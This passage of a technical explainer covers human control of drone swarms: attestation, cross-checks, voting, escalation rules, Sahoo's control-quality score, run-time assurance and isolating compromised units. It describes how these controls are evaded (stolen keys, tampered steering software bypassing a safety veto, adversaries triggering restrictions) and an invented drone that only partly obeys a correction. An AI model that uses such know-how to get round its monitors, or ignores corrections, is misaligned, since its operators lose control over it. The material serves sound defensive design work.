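Proving which software a unit has loaded requires a separate procedure called *remote attestation*. When the unit starts, a protected chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the unit's software. The console sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The console can then compare the fingerprint with that of the approved version, and the random number shows that the reply is not a copy of an earlier one.

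These proofs expose impostors and unauthorised software, but they don't show that a unit's data is accurate or its decisions are sound. A drone running approved software will sign a false position if it receives a counterfeit navigation signal, and it will sign a bad plan if the software has a flaw. An intruder who takes over a running program may leave the start-up fingerprint unchanged, and one who extracts the key can sign any message as that unit.

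In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones that collected data from 20 ground sensors. A language model chose which sensors to visit, using reports of each sensor's data backlog, battery level and radio link. An adversary who altered these reports could divert the drones, leaving data uncollected and causing packet loss.

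A cryptographic check similar to a signature rejected every report that the adversary altered in transit, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But when the adversary controlled the component that compiled and signed the reports, every report passed. Losses were then 3.16 times the normal level, compared with 3.13 times with no defence.

### Cross-checking what units report

Homaei and colleagues detected the compromised component by comparing its reports with information it did not control. They predicted the quality of each radio link from the drones' planned routes and the sensors' positions, and predicted each battery level from earlier readings and records of past transmissions. These checks rejected every altered report when the adversary tried to change the values by a factor of three, and raised false alarms in about 1.2% of rounds.

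A sensor's backlog was not measured independently, but it still had to be consistent with the number of packets collected and the number arriving. If a drone collects 24 packets and at most four new ones can arrive in the meantime, the reported backlog must fall by 20 to 24.

The radio-link check caught every report distorted by 2.6% or more, but only 77% of those distorted by 2% and 10% of those distorted by 1%. Adversaries who kept their changes small enough to stay mostly hidden raised average losses by no more than 8%, so cross-checks can limit the damage from false reports even when they don't detect them. None of the checks identified a fabricated entry in the model's memory of past decisions, although the entry did not increase losses in this simulation.

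Comparing signatures with physical checks also helps diagnose faults. If the signature fails but the data fit the predictions, the message may simply have been damaged in transit. If the signature is valid but the data don't fit, the source itself needs investigation.

A check can also cause its own false alarms. After rejecting a report, the software in this experiment used the last accepted one instead. Correct new readings could then look wrong when compared with that outdated report. Without a rule to prevent such comparisons, the false-alarm rate was 4.6%. Continuing to rely on outdated reports also raised losses to about 5.5 times the normal level, which was worse than having no defence. Losses fell to 2.2 times the normal level when a simple scheduler that ignored the suspect reports took over.

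Units can also cross-check information by comparing what arrives by different routes. Oğuz and colleagues simulated 20 robots in formation behind a leader. Most robots received position data from two others and built backup routes to the leader. If a robot's usual data differed clearly from the data on at least half of its backup routes, it declared a fault and switched to a backup until the fault cleared.

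The method worked best when faults were frequent. When radio noise was low and one faulty source sent bad data 1% of the time, the robots detected about 27% of faults and had a false-alarm rate of 33%. When the source sent bad data more than 35% of the time, they detected more than 75% of faults and the false-alarm rate fell below 10%. With two faulty sources, they detected about 90% of faults once faults occurred 20% of the time. An operator should therefore be more sceptical of an occasional alarm from such a system than of a steady series.

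In a larger simulation of 200 robots, each had a 10% chance of a fault every second. Nearly all kept formation when using the method, whereas without it the formation broke down within 25 seconds. The researchers then raised the chance to 35% for 20 seconds. So many faults then went undetected that about half of the robots dropped out of formation.

When several units observe the same thing, they can vote. The robots in the experiment by Pacheco and colleagues decided only after receiving reports that represented more than two-thirds of the total voting weight. For twelve drones with equal weight, that means nine reports. Three hostile drones can't block a decision by staying silent, because the other nine are enough. If all three send false reports, the others outvote them by at least six to three. Robots that voted against the majority lost weight in later votes, and the system also penalised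 inactive ones. If most robots shared a fault, those with correct information would lose weight.

Votes also need to be independent. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) simulated drones that imitated one another. Majority voting did no better than chance even without malicious drones, and when 5% to 50% of the drones were malicious, its accuracy was between 0 and 25%. A method designed for this problem stayed at 83% or above. Majority voting's poor results are a reason to have each drone record its own observation before it receives any from other drones. They don't justify abandoning voting, because they depend on how the simulations model imitation.

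### What a failed probe means with twelve drones

Sahoo gives no error rates for control probes, so this example assumes that a healthy drone fails 2% of its probes, perhaps because a message goes missing. Probing twelve drones every five minutes for two hours takes 12 × 24 = 288 probes. If all twelve are healthy, the operator should expect 288 × 0.02 ≈ 6 false alarms, or about one every 20 minutes.

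How many alarms are real depends on how common compromise is. Suppose it affects 1% of units, which amounts to one drone in about every eight missions. Out of 1,000 probes, 10 go to compromised drones, and nine of those fail. The other 990 go to healthy drones, and about 20 of those fail. The chance that a failed probe came from a compromised drone is therefore

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 31%

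When compromise is rare, more than two in three alarms are false. But if three of the twelve drones are compromised, 94% of alarms are genuine. The same alarm therefore warrants a very different response on a quiet training flight than in an area where an adversary is known to be active.

The console can remove most false alarms by waiting for a second failure. Suppose it divides each drone's probes into sets of three and flags the drone only if two in a set fail. For a healthy drone, the chance of this is

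3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The mission has 96 sets, so the expected number of false alarms falls from about 6 to about 0.1. If 1% of drones are compromised, a flag is now correct about 89% of the time. If the console instead checked the latest three probes after every new one, it would raise about 0.2 false alarms, because more pairs of failures would count.

Detection takes longer under this rule. A drone that goes wrong just after passing a probe will usually fail the next two, five and ten minutes later. If those two failures fall in different sets, the flag comes after fifteen minutes. To save time, the console could send a second probe 30 seconds after the first failure, but a drone that failed because it was behind a ridge would probably still be there and fail again.

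### Why jamming breaks the calculation

The low false-alarm figure assumes that one failed probe doesn't make another more likely. Jamming can make many drones fail probes at the same time and keep failing them. Suppose it happens in one mission in ten and makes all twelve drones fail three probes in a row, and that healthy drones never fail a probe for any other reason. Over ten missions, that gives 36 failures in 2,880 probes, or 1.25%, which is lower than the 2% assumed before. But in the jammed mission, the two-in-three rule flags all twelve healthy drones. That averages 1.2 false flags per mission, about ten times as many as before.

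Adding more checks may not help, because alive signals, probe replies and signed reports can all depend on the same radio link. If that link fails, the three failed checks count as only one piece of evidence. Oğuz and colleagues' method is similarly limited because it assumes that the leader works and that at least one route to it is free of faults.

When several drones fail the same round of probes, the operator should first suspect a shared cause, such as jamming, a lost relay or a fault in the operator's own station. If failures were independent, three or more of twelve healthy drones would fail the same round in only about 4% of missions. The operator should probe again once contact returns and individually check any drone that still fails. A drone that passes may still be compromised, because an adversary could use jamming as cover for taking it over.

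An adversary can also try to trigger false alarms. Sahoo warns that faked odd behaviour could lead an operator to remove working units from the group, and recommends keeping the alarm thresholds secret and varying them randomly within approved ranges.

### From symptom to next check

When a problem seems to affect the whole group, the cause may be the operator's own equipment. The operator can check this with a spare drone radio on the ground near the console. If the spare also appears silent, the likely causes are the console, its antenna or jamming near the station. A second console with its own link can help to tell these apart. The causes in the table are judgements, since no published data show how often each one occurs in military groups.

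| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One unit falls silent | Terrain, failed radio or battery, local jamming, hostile control | Send a probe through a neighbour, and look for the unit where its default for lost contact should have taken it |
| A unit signals on time but ignores orders | Frozen planning software, mechanical fault, hostile control | Send a probe whose effect a neighbour can measure |
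| A unit acknowledges an order but only partly obeys | Conflicting task, false data, hostile control | Find out which data its plan depends on, and compare them with another source |
| A unit behaves unlike its neighbours | Fault, different task, late arrival, mistaken observers | Check its assigned task, then get measurements from other observers |
| A signature fails but the data fit other evidence | Damage in transit, wrong key or counter | Request the message again by another route |
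| A signature is valid but the data contradict other evidence | Faulty sensor, counterfeit navigation signal, hostile control | Compare the data with a measurement the unit does not control |
| Many units send the same implausible report | Shared map, model or software fault, or units copying each other | Trace the reports to their original source instead of counting them |
| Several units fail checks at the same time | Jamming, lost relay, shared software fault | Look for a shared area, relay or software version, and probe again over another link |
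| All units fall silent or freeze on the screen | Fault in the operator's console, antenna or network; widespread jamming; satellite outage | Test the spare radio and a second console before flagging any unit |
| All units start their default for lost contact while the console looks normal | Fault in the console's outgoing link or alive signals, or jamming of the drones' receivers | Use a second console to listen for the first one's signals |
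| Every check passes but the group's results look wrong | Shared false data, a flaw in approved software, or a hostile unit that obeys orders | Compare the results with a source outside the group |

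## Rules for adding restrictions as control weakens

Tracing a symptom to its cause can take an operator several minutes, and the drones keep working in the meantime. An *escalation rule* adds restrictions or calls in a human when there are signs that control is weakening. (The term doesn't refer to escalating a conflict.) The rule lets the operator investigate a suspect drone while restrictions limit the harm it can do, without having to choose immediately between trusting it fully and recalling it.

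### The parts of a rule

A usable rule has six parts. The example below is for the twelve surveillance drones, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A drone fails two control probes in a set of three |
| Action | It may keep flying and filming in its sector, but may not send reports to headquarters or take on new tasks |
| Authority | The operator can tighten or lift the restriction, but only the commander can change the rule |
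| Time limit | The operator has two minutes to decide |
| Default | If nobody decides in time, the drone flies home |
| Condition for relaxing | The drone passes three probes in a row and a neighbour confirms its position |

Unless a decision has a time limit and a default, the outcome depends on how fast a busy person reacts, as in the US Navy shootdown of December 2024. The default should be the more cautious option. If nobody answers, a request for permission should lapse, and a restriction should stay in place or become stricter.

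In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast. The vehicles could respond to an intruding drone only after a supervisor approved, and the approval counted only while the evidence of a threat was fresh. When approval came within 10 seconds of the sensors confirming the threat, the response went ahead in every run. When it took 20 seconds, the response never did, because the evidence had expired after about 18.5 seconds. The expiry time therefore limits how long a supervisor has to decide. The experiment doesn't show whether a person could decide that quickly, because a script played the supervisor.

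A trigger also has to cover information that fails to arrive, and a limit on a whole group needs a trigger at group level. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, simulated surveillance missions with group limits, such as a cap on total radio transmissions. In one test, four vehicles each kept to their own limit but together broke the group's cap. Drones can exceed irreversibility budgets in the same way.

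The researchers then deleted a message or silenced a vehicle. Across four kinds of violation, an ordinary central monitor gave nine false all-clears because the missing data made it look as if nothing had happened. A version that tracked gaps and silences gave no false all-clears and reported "unknown" instead, which would be a good trigger for a mild restriction.

As with expiring permissions, the time limit for silence is a compromise. In 300 simulated missions with irregular radio contact, a 2-second limit produced about 2.9 false alarms per mission. A 10-second limit produced none, but the monitor took about 9 seconds to detect a jammed vehicle. Kekatos and colleagues considered 5 seconds the best balance, with about one false alarm every two missions.

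### Enforcement outside the unit's planning

Restrictions added in flight, like the limits set before launch, need to be enforced by a component separate from the drone's planning software, because that software may be what the operator is trying to restrain.

Borghoff and colleagues tested how much it matters where a safety veto is applied. Each simulated vehicle had a safety board, a separate program that checked commands against the vehicle's own sensor readings and vetoed dangerous ones. In one arrangement, the software that steered the drone also applied the veto. The researchers tampered with that software so that it ignored the board and flew the drone towards a building, which the drone hit at almost 5 metres per second in all ten runs. They then kept the board and its rules the same but placed an independent gate between the steering software and the autopilot, which let through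 only commands that the board had approved. In ten more runs, the drone stopped about 5.9 metres short of the building every time.

When only the mission was forged and the steering software was intact, the drone stopped in time with or without the gate. A designer who tested only with intact software would therefore have found no reason to add the gate.

Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%. The board, the gate and the steering software also ran on the same computer, so the experiment can't show whether the gate would survive an intruder who took over the whole machine. The full design uses separate analogue circuits, which the team has not yet tested. The board also missed a hazard in an early version, when a software error sent both drones after the same target. They collided because each had only one distance sensor, facing forward, and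 neither sensor detected the other drone.

### Six measures and one score

Sahoo's framework, published in March 2026, is an attempt to measure how much control the operator has at any moment, rather than only checking for single triggers. It uses six measures, each from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Measure | Calculation | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| n₁, interpretation | 1 minus the average difference between what operators meant and what the agent understood | The agent misreads instructions |
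| n₂, correction | The change in behaviour after a correction as a share of the change the operator intended, divided by a target and capped at 1 | The agent acknowledges an order but carries on much as before |
| n₃, belief | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of the largest gap allowed | The agent holds on to a conclusion the operator rejects |
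| n₄, budget | The share of the irreversibility budget that is left | The agent takes actions that are hard to undo |
| n₅, freshness | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed checkpoint, as a share of the longest time allowed | The operator's information about the agent gets old |
| n₆, coherence | The share of units that respond and behave consistently | Units become severed |

The last measure is the *Swarm Coherence Score* (SCS). A unit counts towards it only if it responded correctly to its latest control probe and its behaviour fits its last confirmed orders. For a group of M units:

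SCS = (number of units that meet both conditions) / M

The *Control Quality Score* (CQS) is the lowest of the six measures:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Sahoo uses the minimum, reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest aspect. This minimum determines which of five levels the group is at.

| CQS | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Nothing; routine monitoring |
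| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and probes; the operator actively reviews the measures |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only; irreversibility budgets frozen; a checkpoint before each new series of actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Self-preservation and holding position only; a human must authorise each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return, hold position or power down; no autonomous actions |

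Sahoo wants enforcement from outside the agent at every level, but the paper describes a mechanism only for scores below 0.4, where the enforcing layer removes the agent's tools. It is less clear what would stop an agent at the Restricted level from taking an irreversible action.

### The eight-drone scenario

Sahoo applies the score to the invented eight-drone mission, in which the group watches a contested river crossing.

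| Minute | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ | CQS | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | Normal |

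At minute 23, false sensor data suggests an important target near the crossing, and three drones accept it. The operator schedules more checkpoints and probes those three. At minute 28, the operator orders the drones to disregard the target, but one of the three only partly obeys. The score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones may now take only reversible actions.

Five minutes later, the operator resets the noncompliant drone's beliefs about the target to neutral and has it rebuild them from approved sources. An audit traces the false data to one sensor feed, and the other drones receive a warning about it. At minute 45, a scheduled checkpoint confirms the state of every drone, and the group returns to normal.

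Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating by experiment, so nobody yet knows whether 0.6 is a sensible threshold for freezing a budget. Some of the measures may also be hard to obtain during a mission. The interpretation score is defined as a pre-deployment test, yet in the scenario it falls from 0.95 to 0.91 in flight, and the paper gives no method for measuring it there. Another problem is that the belief score falls whenever the drone and the operator disagree, even if the drone is right and obeys every order.

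### Recalculating the scores

Coherence stays at 1.0 throughout, so the scenario doesn't show what happens when a unit is severed. Under Sahoo's definition, coherence should have fallen to 0.875 at minute 28. One drone kept watching the false target instead of following its latest order, so only seven of the eight drones met both conditions.

That would not have changed the level, because 0.875 counts as normal. A group of 100 with 19 severed units has a coherence of 0.81, which is also normal. In the group of twelve, two severed drones leave coherence at 0.83, still normal. A third lowers it to 0.75, which brings more monitoring but no restrictions. Under the paper's rules, units are isolated when coherence falls below a threshold. The only threshold given is 0.7, and the group of twelve falls below it when a fourth drone is severed. By then the group has also lost the guarantee that it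 can reach exact agreement.

At the other extreme, the restrictions may fall on the wrong drones. If seven of the eight are severed, coherence is 0.125 and the whole group should go to its safe state. The one healthy drone flies home as instructed. The other seven comply only if something on board forces them to, and the operator has lost the last drone that could have monitored them.

The budget measure has the opposite fault, because it lowers the score even when control is perfect. Once a drone has used 20% of its irreversibility budget, the group is no longer at the normal level. Suppose a drone has enough budget for ten reports. Its second report ends normal operation, and its fifth freezes the budget, so it can't send the other five unless the commander intervenes. The same problem appears in the scenario, where the budget measure is 0.71 at minute 33. Used budget can't be recovered,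 so the overall score could reach 0.86 at minute 45 only if someone had added to the budget, and the narrative doesn't include such an addition.

The correction score at minute 28 also depends on an unexplained choice of target. The noncompliant drone made 40% of the intended change, and its score of 0.67 implies that Sahoo divided 0.4 by a target of 0.6. But at minutes 0 and 33, the scores are the same as the results, 0.92 and 0.88, which implies a target of 1. If the target were 1 throughout, the overall score at minute 28 would fall to 0.40, on the edge of the Minimal level, where the drones could only hold position and protect themselves. If the target were 0.6 throughout, the overall score at minute 28 would stay at 0.58, but the score at the start of the mission would be 0.95 instead of 0.92.

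With the published figures, the drone's disobedience has no effect on the overall score, because the belief measure would have kept the score at 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed completely. The minimum reflects only the lowest measure, although Sahoo argues that it captures the combined effect of two measures falling together. An average would still have been worse, because it would have been 0.78 at minute 28 and left the drones unrestricted.

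Using one scale for six different quantities also causes timing problems. To stay above 0.8 between the scenario's 15-minute checkpoints, the freshness measure needs a longest allowed time of more than 75 minutes. If a drone then stopped confirming checkpoints, the score would take over 30 minutes to fall below 0.6. With a longest allowed time of 30 minutes, the measure would react faster, but the group would leave normal operation six minutes after every routine checkpoint. Sahoo's separate rule for missed checkpoints works better here than the score.

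### Possible repairs

The coherence score counts every unit equally, although an armed drone cut off from human control is more dangerous than one carrying only a camera. Designers could weight units by the harm they could do. If one of eight drones is armed and has a weight of 10, and the others each have a weight of 1, the total is 17. Losing control of the armed drone lowers coherence to 7/17, or 0.41, which restricts the group. Losing control of an unarmed drone lowers it only to 16/17, or 0.94.

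Even with weighting, a large group's score can stay normal after an armed drone is severed. If an armed drone has a weight of 10 and an unarmed one has a weight of 1, severing the only armed drone in a group of 100 leaves a score of 99/109, or 0.91, which is still in the normal range. A better rule would add up the weights of the severed units without dividing by the group's total. If restrictions began at 5, one severed armed drone or five severed unarmed ones would trigger them in a group of any size. Someone still has to choose the weights before launch, and a leader unit's weight should include the harm it could do through its followers.

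The budget measure would be more useful if it compared actual use with planned use. The disobedient drone used 17% of its budget in five minutes, compared with about 4% if use were spread evenly over a two-hour mission. Using the budget at four times the planned rate should trigger an alarm, but using half of it by the halfway point should not.

Sahoo's levels also use the same thresholds for tightening and relaxing restrictions. A score that wavered between 0.59 and 0.61 would repeatedly freeze and unfreeze every budget. Engineers usually prevent this with *hysteresis*, making the condition for release stricter than the trigger. For example, the safety boards on Borghoff and colleagues' drones took control when an obstacle was closer than 10 metres and released it only when the obstacle was more than 12 metres away. Similarly, a group restricted at 0.6 might have to stay above 0.7 for five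 minutes before the restriction ended.

### Fixed triggers instead of a score

A simpler design does without a combined score and gives each warning sign its own response. The twelve drones might have rules like these, again with illustrative numbers:

| Trigger | Automatic response | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| A drone is silent for 5 seconds | The others stop relying on its last report | Nobody needs to; it ends when contact returns and the drone passes a probe |
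| A drone only partly obeys an order | That drone may take only reversible actions | The operator |
| Three or more drones fail the same round of probes | No drone takes on new tasks while the operator looks for a shared cause | The operator |
| A fourth drone is severed | The remaining drones return home | The commander |

With fixed triggers, the operator can tell what went wrong from which trigger fired, testers can check each rule separately, and the triggers don't need a common scale. But several mild problems could add up without setting off any rule, so the list needs an entry for combinations, such as any three warnings within ten minutes. *SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design, which combines changing trust ratings between drones with events that call in a human, but it reports tests only in simulation. For now, fixed triggers are the safer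 choice, with Sahoo's measures shown separately on the console for information.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers have already flown one kind of automatic restriction, called *run-time assurance*. A monitor checks the main controller's commands, and a simpler backup controller steps in if they would break a safety limit. The main controller can be a person or any kind of software, and the monitor doesn't depend on how that controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers therefore don't have to repeat the safety checks each time they change the main controller.

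This suits drones that rely on machine learning, because tests before launch can't cover every situation the software will meet. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on the *Simplex architecture*, the classic version of the idea. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller runs alongside a second one based on the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

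In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. A run-time assurance system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student was in effect a severed unit, because the instructor's orders were arriving but nobody was carrying them out.

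The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still succeed. A drone that flies at speed v and can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 7.5 metres, so the switch to the backup has to begin at least 45 metres from the boundary. A tailwind would increase this distance.

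Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16. Their system mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the jet approached a limit rather than switching abruptly. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the jet within limits on altitude, area and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that a separate layer can restrain an uncooperative controller. However, the tests involved only one aircraft, and nobody had tampered with the layer itself.

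In a group, each unit can run its own monitor and backup controller. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* that such a group stays safe, but only if every unit runs the system. That condition fails when some units are compromised. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 15 metres per second. If both brake, a gap of 75 metres is just enough to avoid a collision. If one is hostile and doesn't brake, they collide after about three seconds unless the other moves aside. The healthy drones therefore need larger margins around any unit they can't trust.

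Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe, which allows some flexibility in choosing the backup. They applied this to collision avoidance in groups of F-16s whose controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

After the backup has taken over, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate condition, such as a human's approval. An unlatched system makes sense for a healthy drone that a gust has pushed towards a boundary. If a drone may be hostile, the backup should keep control until the operator releases it.

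False alarms can lead people to switch off an automatic safeguard. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they gave pilots a way to interrupt a manoeuvre. That override is reasonable with a trusted person in the cockpit, but a drone should accept one only as a signed order from its operator. Otherwise, hostile software on board could switch off the drone's restrictions.

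Run-time assurance works best for limits that engineers can state exactly, such as a minimum distance or a maximum altitude. It would not have stopped the drone in Sahoo's scenario, which flew safely while watching the wrong target. Detecting that kind of failure still takes probes, cross-checks and an operator who notices when an order has too little effect.

### When an adversary triggers the restrictions

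An adversary can exploit automatic restrictions by deliberately worsening the measures of control, so that the rules restrict units that are working properly. Sahoo calls this *denial-of-governance*. It makes the drones less useful without a direct attack on them. False evidence that a sensor is compromised could also lead an operator to erase accurate information.

*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) raised this concern before the term existed, warning that automatic responses to faults give an adversary another point of attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that disabling a robot at a critical moment can matter as much as making it do something dangerous. Borghoff and colleagues produced this effect in simulation by stopping the safety board's clock. The board could no longer determine whether its sensor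 readings were recent, so it vetoed every command and grounded a healthy vehicle in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the board instead accepted old readings from sensors that had stopped. An independent timer on the board would prevent both failures.

The invented scenario suggests how much an adversary might gain from false data. One batch keeps the group below the normal level for 22 minutes, including about five at the Restricted level. Across eight drones, that is about 40 drone-minutes of restricted work. Only three drones had accepted the false data, and restricting just those three would have reduced the total to about 15 drone-minutes. But at minute 28 the operator could not be certain that the other five were unaffected.

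Sahoo recommends keeping the thresholds secret, varying them, and including such attacks in testing before deployment. Hidden thresholds help against an adversary who wants to stay just inside them to avoid detection, but they do little against one who wants to cross them. Jamming that drives a score down to 0.1 crosses the threshold whether it is set at 0.55 or 0.65. Random variation also makes the group harder for its own operator to predict. Testing is the most useful of the three because it can reveal which triggers are easy to set off and hard to recover from while there is still time to change them.

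Designers can also match the severity of a restriction to the strength of the evidence. When Kekatos and colleagues deleted messages during a harmless mission, their monitor returned "unknown" for some results but never a false violation. If "unknown" leads only to a mild restriction, such as taking on no new tasks, and anything harsher requires positive evidence or an operator's decision, then jamming alone can't trigger a harsher restriction. The mild restriction should also end soon after contact returns and the drones pass their checks, so that an adversary has to keep jamming to keep them restricted.

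That balance suits an unarmed group. Wrongly restricting an armed unit usually means a missed opportunity, but failing to restrict one that is out of control may kill people. Restrictions on armed units should therefore take effect more readily and be stricter, even though an enemy will sometimes be able to exploit this.

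## Isolating units and re-forming the group

A drone under restrictions still belongs to the group, receiving the others' messages and taking part in their decisions. *Isolation* ends this, either by excluding the unit from the group's communications and decisions or by confining it physically. Isolation is harder to reverse than a restriction, and operators may isolate a unit that was working correctly. This error, called *false isolation*, leaves the group with one fewer healthy member and can give hostile members more influence.

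Sahoo proposes four stages. The operator uses probes to tell responsive units from severed ones, isolates the severed ones, re-forms the rest into a smaller group, and then tries to recover the severed units, starting with the most dangerous. The proposal puts commanders in charge of the process but doesn't cover orders that reach only some units. The table shows one way the steps could work for the twelve surveillance drones.

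| Step | Who decides | If the message misses some units |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the problem | Operator | An unanswered probe counts as silence, not as proof of hostility |
| Withdraw the unit's authority and shared keys | Operator | Healthy drones without the new key can't read the group's messages |
| Tell the others to disregard it | Operator, by signed order | Some drones keep using its reports and counting its votes |
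| Confine or avoid it | Operator, with automatic collision avoidance on each drone | Drones that don't know about it may fly too close |
| Reassign its work | Software proposes, operator approves | Two drones may cover one sector, or none may |
| Recover or disable it | Operator for a recall, commander for anything that may destroy it | It follows the default set before launch |
| Readmit it | Operator after tests, commander if it is armed | Some drones go on ignoring it |

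### Confirming the problem and changing the keys

Sahoo leaves the decision to isolate a drone to people. A drone that notices odd behaviour in a neighbour reports it to the operator instead of raising its own defences. This rule is intended to prevent cascade severance. The operator then looks for a second, independent sign of trouble. Because the suspect drone is already restricted, the operator can usually take a few minutes to check, unless the drone is armed or heading towards people.

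A drone may hold two secret keys, one shared with the whole group for broadcasts and one shared only with the operator's ground station. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes how the ground station can exclude a suspect drone. The station adds the drone to a list of revoked members and broadcasts a signed notice, encrypted with the group key. The suspect drone still has that key, so it could send a fake notice against a healthy drone, but the other drones reject any notice without the station's signature.

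The suspect can also keep reading broadcasts until the station gives everyone else a new group key, so the operator should order one at once rather than wait for the next scheduled change. In *Towards Reliable Service Provisioning for Dynamic UAV Clusters in Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025), the key changes whenever a drone joins or leaves a cluster, and the cluster's leader generates the new one. If the leader is the suspect, the new key has to come from the ground station or the next leader in line.

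Changing the key can also cut off healthy drones. If 10% of messages are lost at random, a single transmission of the new key reaches all eleven remaining drones only 31% of the time. Three transmissions raise this to 99%, but a drone behind a ridge may miss all three and then appear silent too. *P3CDA* (2026), a scheme for verifying drones that move between networks, also requires the remaining drones to update their own credentials after a removal, so a drone that misses the announcement might be unable to prove its identity. The console should record which drones have confirmed the new key and let drones that missed it collect it later with their individual keys.

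Operators have a reason not to change keys at every alarm. *A Re-Keying Game for Encrypted Multi-Agent Control under Persistent Threats* (2026) models a fleet under repeated attack. In one network layout, changing the key only at the first alarm used 27 to 30 keys a day, while changing it at every alarm used 49.

### Keeping one list of members

If the operator tells the group to disregard drone 7 but drone 5 misses the order, drone 5 may keep relaying drone 7's reports under its own name and signature. The other drones would then accept those reports as drone 5's. Each report should therefore carry the identity and signature of the drone that first made it, no matter how many others relay it.

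Votes raise a similar problem. If decisions require more than two-thirds of the members, a group of twelve needs nine votes. After three drones leave the list, the remaining nine need seven. A drone that missed the change will still wait for nine, and it may accept votes from drones that no longer belong. To prevent this, the console can number each version of the member list. Drones can then attach that number to their votes and refuse to combine votes cast under different versions.

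### Why cutting communications does not stop a drone

These steps exclude a unit from the group's decisions but don't stop it from moving. Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboRebound* that defences for ordinary computer networks succeed once the other machines stop accepting messages from the faulty one, but a robot cut off in this way can still crash into things. Their example is a warehouse robot, about the size of a washing machine, that moves at 8 metres per second.

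A healthy unit may also keep moving after it loses contact because its designers programmed it to. In *Resilient Multi-Robot Target Tracking with Sensing and Communication Danger Zones* (2024), a robot with jammed communications keeps tracking targets by itself while it tries to leave the jammed area. If the operator cuts all links to drone 7 when it has ten minutes of battery left, it can still fly 9 km, and the operator may have no way left to recall it.

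It is safer to withdraw the group key but keep the drone's individual link open for orders to hold, return or land. The console should treat anything the drone sends back over that link as unverified. A drone that has false data or is partly broken may well follow the orders, though one under hostile control may ignore them.

Confinement is less dependable, because a tighter geofence works only if the drone's own software or a separate onboard component enforces it. Otherwise the other drones have to stay out of the way, and the area to avoid grows quickly. One minute after the last sighting, a drone flying at 15 metres per second could be anywhere within 900 metres. After five minutes the radius is 4.5 km, which probably covers more than the whole mission area. The operator may have to assign a healthy drone to follow the suspect drone with its camera, move the others to different heights,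 and warn air traffic control.

The operator should keep other drones out of the suspect drone's sector until the operator knows that the suspect has left it. The operator should also wait for a drone to accept the extra work before treating the sector as covered, since the order may not have arrived. If the extra work would overload the remaining drones, it may be better to give up part of the area.

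### A shutdown that needs no message

A unit that must keep renewing its permission to move will stop even if an order to stop never reaches it. Gandhi and colleagues applied this idea by adding two small chips to each robot. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. The chips keep a tamper-evident record of what goes into and out of the main computer.

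The robot periodically sends its latest log to several neighbours. Each neighbour runs the recorded inputs through its own copy of the control software and checks that the outputs match. If they do, the neighbour issues an approval that soon expires. A robot without enough fresh approvals goes into a safe mode, which can be anything from running a simpler controller to cutting off the motors. To guard against three hostile drones, each of the twelve would need approvals from four others, so that at least one came from a healthy drone. A hostile drone that stayed silent or flew away would run out of approvals and go into safe mode.

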